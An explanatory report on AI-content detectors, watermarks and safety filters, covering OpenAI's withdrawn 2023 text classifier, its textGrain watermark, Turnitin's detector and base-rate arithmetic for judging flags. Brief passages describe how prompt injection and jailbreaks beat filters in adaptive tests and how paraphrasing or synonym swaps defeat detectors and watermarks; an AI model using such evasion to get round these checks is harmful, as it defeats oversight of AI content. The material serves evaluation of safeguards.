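# AI safety tools that were publicly promoted and later withdrawn or found weak

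## What are these tools, and what does an advertised accuracy figure mean?

AI safeguards are technical measures meant to prevent or reveal harmful content or harmful use of an AI system. Some work while a chatbot is answering, for example by blocking a request for weapons instructions. Others help a teacher or a platform find out where an essay or a photograph already in circulation came from. Companies advertise many of these tools with an accuracy figure, and others act on it. Universities use text detectors to police coursework, and lawmakers have begun to require marks on AI content. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) collected 43 American and European bills and laws on the subject from 2022 to the start of 2025, seven of them enacted.

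### Four kinds of tool

A detector is software that judges whether AI made a text, image, audio clip or video. Many detectors are classifiers, which are models trained on large collections of human and machine content to sort inputs into categories. Others measure perplexity, which is roughly how improbable a text's words are according to a language model. Machine prose tends to be more predictable than human prose, but some human prose is also very predictable, so these detectors can wrongly flag it as AI-written.

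A watermark is a hidden signal put into content as it is generated, which a matching detector can find later. *Detecting AI fingerprints* (Srinivasan, 2024) compares the usual method for text to loading dice. A language model picks each word partly at random. The developer uses a secret scheme to make the model favour certain words depending on what came before, and the detector checks whether those words appear more often than chance allows. The method only works when the model has a choice of words. A children's story allows many choices, correct computer code far fewer, and a recital of the Declaration of Independence none. The developer also has to cooperate, because nobody can look for the bias without knowing the scheme.

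Provenance metadata, such as C2PA Content Credentials, serves a similar purpose. It is signed information about a file's origin that is attached to the file. Fábrega and colleagues found that bills sometimes use "watermarking" to mean only hidden signals, sometimes to include metadata, and sometimes to cover every way of tracing content, so a promise to watermark can mean different things.

A filter is a classifier that blocks harmful requests before they reach an AI model or harmful answers before they reach the user. A moderation classifier looks for harmful posts on a platform, which then removes the flagged posts, limits their reach or passes them to human reviewers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, but vulnerable to some attacks. The attacks on chatbots are mostly jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model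 that get past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works for many kinds of forbidden requests.

### Two error rates and a base rate

All of these tools can make two kinds of error, so it takes at least two numbers to describe a tool's accuracy. The true positive rate is the share of the items a tool should flag that it does flag. The false positive rate is the share of other items that it wrongly flags. Both rates are measured on items for which the tester already knows the right answer. A teacher with a flagged essay doesn't know the answer and needs to know how likely it is that AI wrote the essay. That likelihood also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all items checked that the tool should flag. The base rate is a property of the essays being checked, not of the tool.

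Take an invented detector with a true positive rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%, and run it on 10,000 essays, of which 2%, or 200, are AI-made. It flags 198 of the 200. It also flags 1% of the 9,800 human essays, which is 98 students who did nothing wrong. Of the 296 flags, then, 198 are correct, or about 67%. The detector has still returned the right verdict on 9,900 essays out of 10,000, so its maker can truthfully call it 99% accurate while a third of the accusations are false. (A program that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate on the same pile.)

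In general, with a base rate *b*,

share of flags that are correct = (true positive rate × *b*) / (true positive rate × *b* + false positive rate × (1 − *b*)).

For the invented detector the formula gives:

| Base rate | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1% | 50% |
| 2% | 67% |
| 12% | 93% |
| 24% | 97% |
| 50% | 99% |

Schnell (2026) does the same calculation in *Who Wrote This?* for a detector that catches 95% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones. About 16% of its flags are correct if 1% of the essays are AI-written, and 95% are correct if half of the essays are.

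Real base rates vary a good deal. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, ranging from 11.6% on the most heavily linked sites to 27.5% on the least. HEPI's *AI detectors and the fairness gap* cites a 2026 survey of British undergraduates in which 94% used generative AI for assessed work, but only 12% put AI text straight into what they handed in, up from 3% in 2024. A university therefore faces a much lower base rate if it wants to catch pasted text than if it wants to catch any use of AI.

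Schnell points out that a detector's "98% AI-generated" may be a rescaled model score, or an estimate of how many sentences look machine-made. Most people would read it as a 98% chance that AI wrote the essay. Even if the figure were a true probability, it would hold only for the base rate that the maker assumed when calibrating the tool.

### Moving the threshold

Most detectors and filters produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as a flag. Raising it spares innocent people and lets more of the guilty through. Suppose the maker of the invented detector could choose among three settings, again with 200 AI essays among 10,000:

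| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate | AI essays missed | Students wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99.9% | 5% | 0 | 490 | 29% |
| Middle | 99% | 1% | 2 | 98 | 67% |
| High | 90% | 0.1% | 20 | 10 | 95% |

The best setting depends on how harmful a false accusation is compared with missing an AI-written essay, which is for the school to judge. Srinivasan thinks even a 1% false positive rate is unlikely to be good enough for many uses, including education.

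In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) measured this trade-off in the commercial detector Originality.ai. Raising its threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 lowered its false positive rate from 0.27% to 0.11%, but raised the share of text by the model Claude Opus 4 that it missed from 30% to 42%. They propose that an institution first set the highest false positive rate it will tolerate, then compare how much AI text each tool catches within that limit. They write that published accuracy claims rarely allow this comparison because the claims often use private data and a single threshold.

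The choice of which labels count as a detection can act as a hidden threshold, so a maker could honestly advertise very different false positive rates for the same tool. The detector GPTZero labels documents "AI", "Mixed" or "Human" and gives a confidence level. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested it on essays from before ChatGPT existed. The false positive rate was very low when only "AI" verdicts counted, and about ten times higher when "Mixed" verdicts also counted and lower confidence was accepted.

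No setting removes both errors as long as people and machines sometimes write the same things. Schnell shows that if human and AI texts are equally common, the lowest average error any detector can reach is ½(1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, ranges from 0, when the two sources produce texts with identical probabilities, to 1, when they have no possible text in common. At a TV of 0.9, even the best possible detector gets 5% of cases wrong. Longer texts can lower this minimum because they contain more evidence, but a better algorithm cannot.

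### Static and adaptive tests

Error rates also depend on whether anyone is trying to beat the tool. A static test runs a safeguard against a fixed set of attacks or samples that the testers collected in advance. In an adaptive test, the attackers know the defence and adjust to it. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the two kinds of test for defences against prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that an AI system will read. On one small open model, the best attack's average success rate across the defences was 21.7% in static tests and 41.8% in adaptive ones. On a second model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

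This does not make the static figure false. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), which puts several published defences through adaptive attacks, states that its results come from a harder test and are not a correction of the original papers. A static test is inexpensive, and anyone can repeat it on a rival product. It may also be a fair model of a careless student who pastes in whatever the chatbot produced, but not of someone who has a reason to get past the tool and time to try again. Adaptive results depend on the attackers' skill and budget, so a reassuring number may only mean that the testers gave up early.

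### Why a good result may not carry over

Even when nobody is trying to fool it, a tool can do well in its maker's test and badly in use because the content or the people differ from those in the test. New AI generators are the clearest example. In *SciFigDetect* (2026), an image detector that the testers had trained on scientific figures from one generator was 97.57% accurate on that generator's figures and 28.40% accurate on another's. Training on both raised average accuracy above 95%, but that improvement may not extend to a third generator.

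Ordinary handling of images also makes detectors less accurate. *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026) notes that many standard image tests use clean files straight from the generator, whereas images in circulation have been compressed, screenshotted or re-photographed. *Spherical Multi-Prototype Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) found that most of the existing detectors it tested did well on a standard benchmark but scored between 46% and 75% on images from the wild. Random guessing would be expected to score about 50% on a balanced set. The paper's new method stayed between 95% and 98%, so the drop is not inevitable, though that result comes from the method's own developers.

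A text detector's accuracy depends partly on how the user prompts the model that writes the text. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that three commercial detectors missed 1% or less of AI text written from a plain prompt, but between 10% and 18% when the model was imitating a particular author. Epoch AI recorded which versions it tested in June 2026, because makers can update a detector without notice. A result can therefore also go out of date because the detector has improved.

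Failures are hardest to foresee for groups of people the test left out. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays written by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-written. Other researchers later built detectors specifically for essays from a graduate admissions exam and reported near-perfect results, with no disadvantage for non-native writers. Schnell sees no contradiction, because the two teams tested different tools on different writing.

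Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, used a neater design to separate style from authorship. They took manuscripts by non-native academics together with the versions that human editors had corrected, 135,389 pairs in all, and ran 13 publicly available detectors on them. On the documents from before ChatGPT, false positive rates ran from 0.0% to 100.0% depending on the detector. Editing alone moved the results, and in opposite directions: one detector's false positive rate fell from 16.7% to 7.6% after the human edits, and another's rose from 19.9% to 27.3%. (Jeong works for the editing company that supplied the documents.)

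Visokay and colleagues provide perhaps the clearest measurement of an error rate that did not hold outside its benchmark. They set an open detector's threshold so that it would flag 1% of the benchmark's human text, then ran it on web pages from before 2022, when there was hardly any AI text. It flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones. The false flags clustered by website, which suggests that page templates were triggering the detector. If the invented detector had a false positive rate of 28.5%, only about 7% of its flags would be correct at a 2% base rate. But a commercial detector from the same developer flagged just 2 of the 20,100 old pages it was tested on, so the open detector's high error rate on bilingual pages is weak evidence about detectors in general.

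### Four outcomes that people confuse

Safeguards that disappoint can end in different ways, which the word "failed" doesn't distinguish. A maker may withdraw a tool after release, as OpenAI did with its text classifier, the best-known withdrawal. Or a maker may announce a tool and never deliver it. OpenAI's text watermark is close to this second case. According to Fábrega and colleagues, the company developed a scheme and then decided not to deploy it. Outsiders can test a released tool while it is available, but for an undelivered tool they have only the maker's claims about its accuracy.

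Other tools remain available after tests have found them weak. Jabarian and Imas tested an old open-source detector, trained on the output of the 2019 model GPT-2, and it labelled about 90% or more of human passages as AI at every fixed threshold they tried. A detector of the same family was still available in 2026, when Park and colleagues tested it and found a false positive rate of 93%. Some makers repair a tool after criticism. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people routinely find new jailbreaks and developers update their models in response, and many current models now resist most of the older methods. After a repair, earlier test results are still accurate for the version tested.

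None of these outcomes measures a tool's quality by itself. A company can drop a working tool because customers dislike it, or keep a poor one because nobody has complained. Readers also need the dated announcement and the dated notice of removal to tell whether a company launched a tool with fanfare or dropped it quietly.

### Why the known cases give no failure rate

A claim about a safeguard can be checked only if the maker made it publicly and there is other evidence to compare it with, such as an outside test, a withdrawal notice or a reply from the company. These conditions limit which cases can be studied and skew the selection toward failures, because a detector that wrongly accuses a student is more newsworthy than one that works as described for three years. No public register lists the safeguards that companies have announced, released, changed or dropped, so twenty documented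 failures could come from thirty tools or from a thousand.

Documented cases may also understate how often these tools are weak, because researchers test what they can access. That favours products with a public interface over the filters and moderation systems that run inside a company, where weaknesses can go unrecorded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that evidence on how well safeguards work across real uses is limited, and that developers vary widely in how much they share. The results companies do publish may not be comparable. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* reports that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards are effective or to compare them across models. A buyer can learn from documented cases how a particular test result differed from a particular claim, but not how often such differences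 occur.

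## Why did OpenAI withdraw its AI-text detector?

OpenAI put a free AI-text detector on its website on 31 January 2023 and had taken it down by 20 July, citing a "low rate of accuracy". The company had already disclosed the low accuracy on the day it launched the tool.

### How the classifier worked

According to OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), the tool was a language model fine-tuned (trained further for one task) on pairs of texts about the same topic, one written by a person and the other by an AI model. The human texts came from sources that OpenAI believed were written by humans, such as its models' training data. OpenAI split each human text into a prompt and a response, then had its own and other companies' models respond to the same prompt. Because both texts in a pair shared a topic, the classifier had to learn from how they were written.

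OpenAI tested the classifier on what it called a "challenge set" of English texts. The classifier labelled 26% of the AI-written texts and 9% of the human-written ones "likely AI-written". OpenAI did not describe the set in the launch post. If the texts were unusually hard, as the name suggests, the classifier may have done better on ordinary coursework, but the post gives no figure for that. The 9% false positive rate is surprising because OpenAI also wrote that it had set the web tool's threshold to keep false positives low.

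The company listed six limitations:

- The classifier was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters and sometimes wrong on longer ones.
- It sometimes labelled human writing as AI-written with confidence.
- It did much worse in languages other than English and was unreliable on computer code.
- It could not judge very predictable text. A list of the first 1,000 prime numbers is the same whoever writes it.
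- People could edit AI text to evade it.
- On writing very different from its training data, it was sometimes extremely confident and wrong.

### What a flag was worth

Suppose a school had run the classifier on 1,000 essays, 100 of them AI-written, and it had performed as it did on the challenge set. It would have flagged 26 of the AI-written essays and 81 of the 900 human-written ones, so only 24% of its flags would have been correct. Among the essays it didn't flag, about 8% would have been AI-written, compared with 10% of all the essays. A flag would have been more likely right than wrong only if more than a quarter of the essays were AI-written.

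OpenAI told users not to make the classifier their "primary decision-making tool", and these numbers support that advice. But it also listed academic dishonesty among the problems good classifiers could help with, and it expected the tool to affect educators. The launch post gave both error rates but didn't show how to calculate the chance that a flagged student had used AI, so a teacher who read "9%" could easily have thought that a flag was 91% certain.

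### What changed in six months

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI Sunsets Generative AI Text Detection Tool* is a typical account of the withdrawal. It says OpenAI "quietly" shut down a tool whose accuracy "hovered at a paltry 26%", days after OpenAI and other companies had promised to do the opposite. The 26% was the classifier's true positive rate, not its accuracy, which would have been 58.5% on a set with equal numbers of human and AI texts, still a poor result. The article also describes the tool as made only to detect OpenAI's own output, but OpenAI had trained it on text from several developers' models. The promise, as OpenAI worded it in the withdrawal note, concerned audio and visual content, so dropping a text detector did not break it.

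The Decoder's *OpenAI discontinues its AI text detector due to lack of accuracy* is closer to the record. It points out that OpenAI had always known about the weakness and had disclosed it. It also suggests, without evidence, that the release may have been a kind of "anti-marketing" meant to show that AI detectors don't work. OpenAI said at launch that it was releasing the tool to get feedback on "whether imperfect tools like this one are useful". Neither outlet nor OpenAI's note cites a test that contradicted the January figures, so as far as the public record shows, the tool OpenAI withdrew was about as inaccurate as the company had said.

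It is unclear why OpenAI accepted 26% in January but not in July. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with companies on guidance for synthetic media, partly explains the withdrawal in *How OpenAI is building disclosure into every DALL-E image*, which attributes it to a classifier "not meeting accuracy goals". The launch post listed no such goals, so users could not have known how accurate the tool had to be for OpenAI to keep it. Perhaps OpenAI treated the release as an experiment and ended it when the feedback was poor.

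The classifier may also have become less accurate after its release. Newer models could have written text unlike its training data, and in 2023 academic researchers trained a paraphrasing model whose rewrites evaded several common detectors, including OpenAI's. But OpenAI had warned of both weaknesses that January, and it did not publish later error rates that could show whether accuracy fell.

The notice was two sentences at the top of a six-month-old post. "Quietly" fairly describes where OpenAI put the news, though the note gives a date and a plain reason. The notice was adequate for someone returning to use the tool, but not for a teacher who had acted on a flag in March or for the student concerned, because it gave no advice about earlier results. OpenAI had been meeting American educators and collecting their feedback through a form, so it could have reached at least some of them. It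 is not known how many relied on the tool.

### The older detector that stayed

OpenAI could end the 2023 classifier because the tool ran on the company's own website. In November 2019, by contrast, it had released an earlier detector's code and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) along with the largest version of its GPT-2 language model, to help others detect GPT-2's output. Anyone could copy the detector's files, and many people did.

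OpenAI's older detector, built to recognise text from GPT-2, is still in circulation. Microsoft's model catalogue lists it as *roberta-base-openai-detector*, a version of the general language model RoBERTa that OpenAI fine-tuned on GPT-2's output. Tests by Jabarian and Imas and by Park and colleagues show that detectors of this family do badly on human writing today. In January 2023 OpenAI called its new classifier "significantly more reliable" than the old one on text from recent systems, but the new classifier is the one it later withdrew.

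### A slower release for images

OpenAI's next detector was for images from DALL·E 3, its image generator. Partnership on AI reports that the company had learned from the text classifier and chose to release this more accurate detector slowly. In a case study for Partnership on AI (2024), OpenAI explained that metadata helps viewers only if their browser or platform supports it, and that motivated people could evade watermarks relatively easily. It wanted a classifier because one might at least survive simple changes to an image.

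In May 2024 OpenAI opened applications to research labs and research-oriented journalism non-profits. Its *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) reports that, in internal tests, an early version of the classifier recognised about 98% of DALL·E 3 images and wrongly flagged less than 0.5% of images that were not AI-generated. Compression, cropping and changes in saturation had little effect, but some other modifications made it less accurate. It flagged 5% to 10% of images from other companies' generators.

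The classifier was far better at telling DALL·E 3 images from photographs than from other generators' images. In a set of 1,000 images with 100 from DALL·E 3, at least 96% of the images it flagged as DALL·E 3's would be correctly identified if the other 900 were ordinary photographs, but only 52% to 69% if they came from rival generators. Those errors would matter to someone trying to trace a picture to OpenAI, but not to a journalist who only wants to know whether it is AI-generated.

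### The text watermark that OpenAI held back

In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had built a watermark for text and not released it. On 4 August OpenAI added its reasons to the May post. It wrote that the method was "highly accurate" and withstood local tampering such as paraphrasing. But translating the text or having another model reword it could remove the signal, which made the watermark "trivial" for bad actors to get around. OpenAI also worried that it could stigmatise people who use AI as a writing aid, such as non-native English speakers. Others might hold their use of AI against them even when the watermark identified it correctly, which is a different problem from a detector mistaking their own writing for a machine's.

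OpenAI was also concerned about volume, because even a low false positive rate produces many false flags if enough text goes through the detector. At a hypothetical rate of one in 10,000, a billion human texts would yield 100,000 false flags. Checking more texts does affect more people, but it does not make any single flag less trustworthy. OpenAI was also looking at signed metadata for text, which it said would have no false positives, though it was too early to judge how well that would work.

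OpenAI did not include the watermark's error rates, so these reasons are hard to weigh. Ease of evasion did not stop the company from releasing the 2023 classifier, which it knew people could evade by editing the text. A watermark may still catch students who paste in an answer unchanged, even if someone determined to cheat can remove it.

### From guessing to checking for marks

In 2026 OpenAI turned to tools that look for signals its own products add. On 19 May, OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced that its images would carry SynthID, Google DeepMind's invisible watermark, alongside the C2PA metadata they already had. The company also opened a public preview of a tool that checks uploaded images for both. OpenAI added audio support in July, and the tool now also accepts PDFs, but not plain text.

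A positive result means that OpenAI's tools generated or processed the file, not necessarily that AI made everything in it. If the tool finds nothing, the result is inconclusive, since people can strip the signals. EBU Spotlight (2026), a publication of the European Broadcasting Union, adds that the tool would also miss images OpenAI's models made before the watermarking began.

*Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (Ali, 2026) reports an outside test of the tool on 200 real photographs and 200 images attributed to OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 model, which people had posted on the social network X between 21 and 28 April. The tool found the watermark in none of the photographs and in 36 of the AI images (18%). None of the 145 AI images posted before 25 April had a detectable mark, which suggests that OpenAI only started adding them around then.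 Of the 55 posted from that day on, the tool recognised 36, or about 65%. Ali could not verify where the images came from, so some of those 55 may have been older or not OpenAI's. X removes metadata from uploads, so the test covered only the watermark. Finding no watermark in 200 photographs is good evidence that the false positive rate is low, but Ali calculates that it could still be as high as 1.83%.

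### A text watermark after all

OpenAI eventually released a watermark for text. On 5 October 2026 it announced that it would start marking eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the European Union within weeks, using a method called textGrain, and that business customers anywhere could switch it on. The immediate cause was the EU's AI Act, which requires providers to make generated text identifiable by machines. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) still calls text watermarking an early technology "with significant limitations".

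In *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026), an interview for a Chinese science newspaper, the textGrain paper's first author, Li Xiang, explains the method with an unfinished sentence about the weather. If the model is equally likely to choose "warm" or "cold" next, half of the possible secret keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged over all keys, the two words remain equally likely, but each key biases the model's choices in a particular direction, and the detector looks for that bias. The developers use what they call an entropy budget to limit how much of the model's freedom of choice the watermark may use up.

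*OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports OpenAI's results at a target false positive rate of 1%. On psychology texts, the detector found about 80% of watermarked passages of 200 tokens (words or parts of words) and about 95% of those of 400 tokens. It did substantially worse on mathematics, which allows less choice of wording. Editing reduced detection the most. In a test on 400-token texts, detection fell from 92% to 66% when 10% of the words were replaced with synonyms, and to 17% when 25% were replaced.

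The table repeats the earlier calculation for each of these tools, again assuming 1,000 items, 100 of which are the kind the tool is meant to detect. The error rates come from OpenAI's own tests on different material, so they can't be used to rank the tools.

| Tool and test | True positive rate | False positive rate | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 text classifier, challenge set | 26% | 9% | 24% |
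| DALL·E 3 classifier, against images not made by AI | about 98% | under 0.5% | at least 96% |
| DALL·E 3 classifier, against other generators' images | about 98% | 5–10% | 52–69% |
| textGrain, 400 tokens of psychology, unedited | about 95% | 1% | 91% |
| textGrain, 400 tokens, 25% of words replaced | 17% | 1% | 65% |

Heavy editing mostly makes the textGrain detector miss watermarked texts. In the last row, it misses 83 of 100, though most of its flags are still correct. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a student did not use ChatGPT.

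OpenAI reported that textGrain "matched or exceeded" the other methods it tested, including SynthID for text, but according to Rijo it gave no figures. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026) reach a less favourable result by mathematical analysis in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*. They consider a text of *n* tokens in which editing leaves the signal in only a fraction of about *n*^(−*p*), while the model's uncertainty about each word shrinks like *n*^(−*q*). A larger *p* means heavier editing, and a larger *q* means more predictable text. In textGrain's basic setting, detection is possible in very long texts only if *p* + *q* < ½. For Gumbel-max, an older watermark by Scott Aaronson, who also co-wrote the 2023 launch post, the condition is 2*p* + *q* < 1. At *q* = 0.4, for example, textGrain is detectable for *p* below 0.1 and Gumbel-max for *p* below 0.3.

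So textGrain tolerates less editing whenever *q* is above zero. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee construct a toy watermark that preserves just as much of the model's freedom of choice and can still be detected where textGrain cannot, so preserving that freedom does not require this lower tolerance. Their conditions apply as texts grow without limit and do not predict a detection rate for a 400-token essay.

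OpenAI has also restricted who can use its detector. Anyone could use the 2023 classifier, and the company hoped to learn from its public use. Only approved researchers and expert organisations can use the textGrain detector, and OpenAI cites the risk of false positives and missed watermarks as a reason. *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) notes that a newsroom might qualify, but ordinary users cannot paste in a text and check it. The restriction protects students from teachers who would read too much into a flag, but it also means that students cannot use the detector to check an accusation themselves.

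## How do commercial detectors compare with their advertised accuracy?

Companies that sell detectors advertise much better error rates than the poor ones OpenAI published for its free classifier. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes that well-known products make largely unverified claims of up to 99.6% accuracy, and cites a 2024 survey in which two thirds of American teachers used detectors regularly. Recent tests suggest that the best commercial detectors have very low false positive rates on ordinary English prose written without AI. Their detection rates for AI text fall further short of the advertised figures, and there is no agreement on how to classify text that a person wrote and an AI polished.

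### From predictability to trained classifiers

The simplest detectors measure how predictable a text is. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, use entropy:

entropy = −(1/*N*) Σ log P(*dᵢ* | *d*₁, …, *dᵢ*₋₁)

Here *d*₁ to *d_N* are the tokens of the text, and P is the probability that a language model gives each token based on the ones before it. Perplexity is the exponential of entropy, so both rank texts in the same order. In a Czech collection of mostly news and magazine articles, the average entropy was 2.14 for the AI texts and 3.30 for the human ones.

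A detector might therefore flag any text that scores below the midpoint, 2.72. But human-written thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021 averaged 2.34, with a standard deviation of 0.36, because abstracts are more predictable than magazine prose. If their scores follow a bell curve, that threshold would wrongly flag about 85% of them.

A second group of detectors makes subtler comparisons, such as how probable a text is according to two different language models, and a third group consists of trained classifiers. Park and colleagues, who tested no commercial products, found that false positive rates on manuscripts from before ChatGPT varied widely, partly by group. The four detectors that used simple word statistics wrongly flagged at least 99.8% of the manuscripts, the second group between 0.0% and 25.2%, and the trained classifiers between 16.7% and 93.1%. Park and colleagues put every score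 on a scale from 0 to 1 and used a threshold of 0.5 throughout, so some of the worst results may reflect a badly placed threshold.

Even a trained detector can still fail on a different genre of text. Al Ali and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a Czech collection. It was 99.2% accurate on new texts from that collection but wrongly flagged 80.2% of the thesis abstracts.

### Edited writing has no single right answer

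Benchmarks and commercial detectors define AI text differently, so a student's essay tidied by a chatbot could get different verdicts even if every system works as intended. The benchmarks in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) count such an essay as AI prose however light the edit, and in one of them the lightest edits change a median of 2% of the words. The commercial detector Pangram labels a text AI-assisted only once the editing passes a certain amount. GPTZero's "AI written" label covers human text that AI has rewritten.

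Schnell distinguishes three questions that a detector's score tends to conflate: whether a text resembles machine writing, what process produced it, and whether a particular person wrote it under particular conditions. A misconduct hearing must answer the last question, but a detector analyzes only the finished text.

### Turnitin's 1% claim

Turnitin, whose software many universities already used to check for plagiarism, added an AI detector in April 2023. According to Vanderbilt University's *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023), the company enabled it with less than 24 hours' notice and at first gave customers no way to turn it off. Turnitin claimed a false positive rate of 1%.

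Seven weeks after the launch, Turnitin (2023) reported that real-world use was giving different results from its lab tests. The company had run 800,000 pre-ChatGPT papers through the detector and now said that the false positive rate was under 1% for documents that the tool rated as more than 20% AI-written. False positives were more common below 20%, but K-12 Dive pointed out that Turnitin didn't disclose by how much.

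Turnitin considered hiding scores below 20%, but teachers objected, and it added an asterisk to them instead. Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026) reports that scores from 1% to 19% now appear as an asterisk. Turnitin also raised the minimum length from 150 to 300 words and changed how it handled the first and last sentences of a document.

The company also gave a "sentence-level false positive rate" of about 4%, which Chechitelli explains in *Understanding the false positive rate for sentences of our AI writing detection* as the likelihood that a highlighted sentence is human-written. That is the share of flags that are wrong, not a false positive rate, so it could be higher at a school whose students rarely used AI. Just over half of the wrongly highlighted sentences were right next to AI writing.

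According to Turnitin's post, the detector had processed 38.5 million submissions by 14 May 2023 and reported more than 20% AI writing in 9.6% of them, or about 3.7 million. If Turnitin's false positive rate of 1% was correct, the detector could have wrongly flagged up to 385,000 papers in its first weeks, and about 90% or more of its flags were right.

### Why universities switched it off

Vanderbilt disabled Turnitin's AI detector in August 2023. It had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022, and it reasoned that a 1% false positive rate could have meant about 750 wrongly labelled papers. That figure is hypothetical, since the detector did not exist in 2022, though people sometimes repeat it as a count of students accused. Vanderbilt also objected that Turnitin would not explain in any detail how the detector worked. Montclair State University's *Automatic Detection of AI Writing*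 records a similar decision in November 2023, and the University of Waterloo's *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) records another in September 2025.

Washington State University cancelled its contract for Turnitin's AI detector in February 2026 but kept the plagiarism software. The vice provost's memo to instructors, *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software* (Davis, 2026), reports that the university ran 148,547 assessments through the detector in autumn 2024. It estimates that, at a 1% false positive rate, the detector probably flagged almost 1,485 in error. This assumes that people wrote all the assessments. If AI had written a tenth of them, the estimate would fall to about 1,337.

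Vanderbilt and Washington State each multiplied a claimed error rate by their own number of papers. These calculations show what a 1% rate would mean at a large institution, but they are not evidence that Turnitin understated the rate. Vanderbilt says it spent several months "using and testing" the tool but gives no error rate of its own. The Washington State memo attributes a rate of 1–2% to Turnitin, citing a law library's web guide, whereas Turnitin's 2023 post gave a rate below 1% for documents over the 20% mark.

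The memo also reports that between 2023 and 2025, 33% of the hearing boards' cases about AI use ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the accuser had submitted only a detector's result as evidence. This isn't a false positive rate either, since some of those students may have used AI. It does show instructors relying on the score alone, although Turnitin's own guide now says that a score should not be the sole basis for action against a student. The memo adds that students could not see the report before their instructor did, so they could not raise a problem first.

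Some Washington State faculty objected to the cancellation. *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*, a post on the faculty senate's forum, complains that the change came mid-semester without warning and that instructors lacked support for dealing with substantial unauthorised AI use, especially in online and writing-heavy courses. Cancelling the detector removed one source of false accusations but did not give these instructors another way to find cheating.

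### The finding about non-native writers

Both universities mentioned bias against people writing in a second language. The best-known evidence is *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), by Weixin Liang and colleagues, which tested seven detectors on 91 essays from a Chinese forum, written for the TOEFL, an English proficiency test. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged about 61% of these essays as AI-generated, but they were nearly perfect on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. Eighty-nine of the TOEFL essays were flagged by at least one detector, and the 18 flagged by all seven had unusually low perplexity. Schnell adds that the average false positive rate fell to 11.6% after AI had revised the essays, so AI assistance made them look more human to the detectors.

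Al Ali and colleagues ran the same English essays through a newer commercial detector, Plagramme, which wrongly flagged 23.1% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. That is a large improvement but still a serious bias. The detector's scores had almost no correlation with entropy, so low perplexity does not seem to explain the remaining gap.

In Czech, the same detector wrongly flagged 2% of essays by non-native speakers and 1% of those by native-speaking schoolchildren, a difference of one essay in samples of 100. The non-native writing also had higher entropy, meaning it was less predictable. A limited vocabulary makes text more predictable, but grammatical mistakes make it less so. Al Ali and colleagues think the mistakes have the larger effect in Czech because its word forms are more complex.

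*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, a more recent study of real applications to an American master's programme, found no evidence that false positive rates differed for international applicants or for people who had taken an English test. The programme was competitive, so the result may not apply to weaker writers. The 2023 figure is still good evidence about the seven detectors tested then, but it is not a current estimate for GPTZero or Pangram.

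### What the newer tests found

Jabarian and Imas tested Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and an old open-source detector on 1,992 passages. The human texts came from news, blogs, consumer reviews, novels, restaurant reviews and résumés, but not student coursework. Four AI models wrote matching texts. On medium and long passages, Pangram almost never mistook human text for AI text or AI text for human text. It was also the only detector that kept its false positive rate at or below 0.5% without losing much ability to catch AI text. According to The Decoder's *Pangram achieves near-perfect results in AI text detection tests, study reveals*, GPTZero and Originality.ai kept false positives at or below 1% on longer texts but struggled with very short ones.

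Other researchers have found similarly low false positive rates. Epoch AI tested detectors on 495 passages that 99 people wrote before ChatGPT. The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style* reports that Pangram and GPTZero flagged none and Originality.ai flagged 19, or 3.8%. In the admissions study, Pangram wrongly labeled 0.3% of pre-ChatGPT applicants "AI", and GPTZero wrongly gave 0.8% its high-confidence "AI" verdict.

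The makers' claims are more precise than these tests can confirm. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, collected the claims in an appendix. Pangram advertises 99.98% accuracy on AI-generated text, with near-zero false positives. GPTZero advertises a false positive rate of 0.08% and says it catches 99.60% of AI text. If a detector flags none of 495 human passages, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. Confirming a rate of 0.08% would take roughly 3,750 human texts without a single error. (Such figures can also have legal consequences, as in the US Federal Trade Commission's case against the detector maker Workado.)

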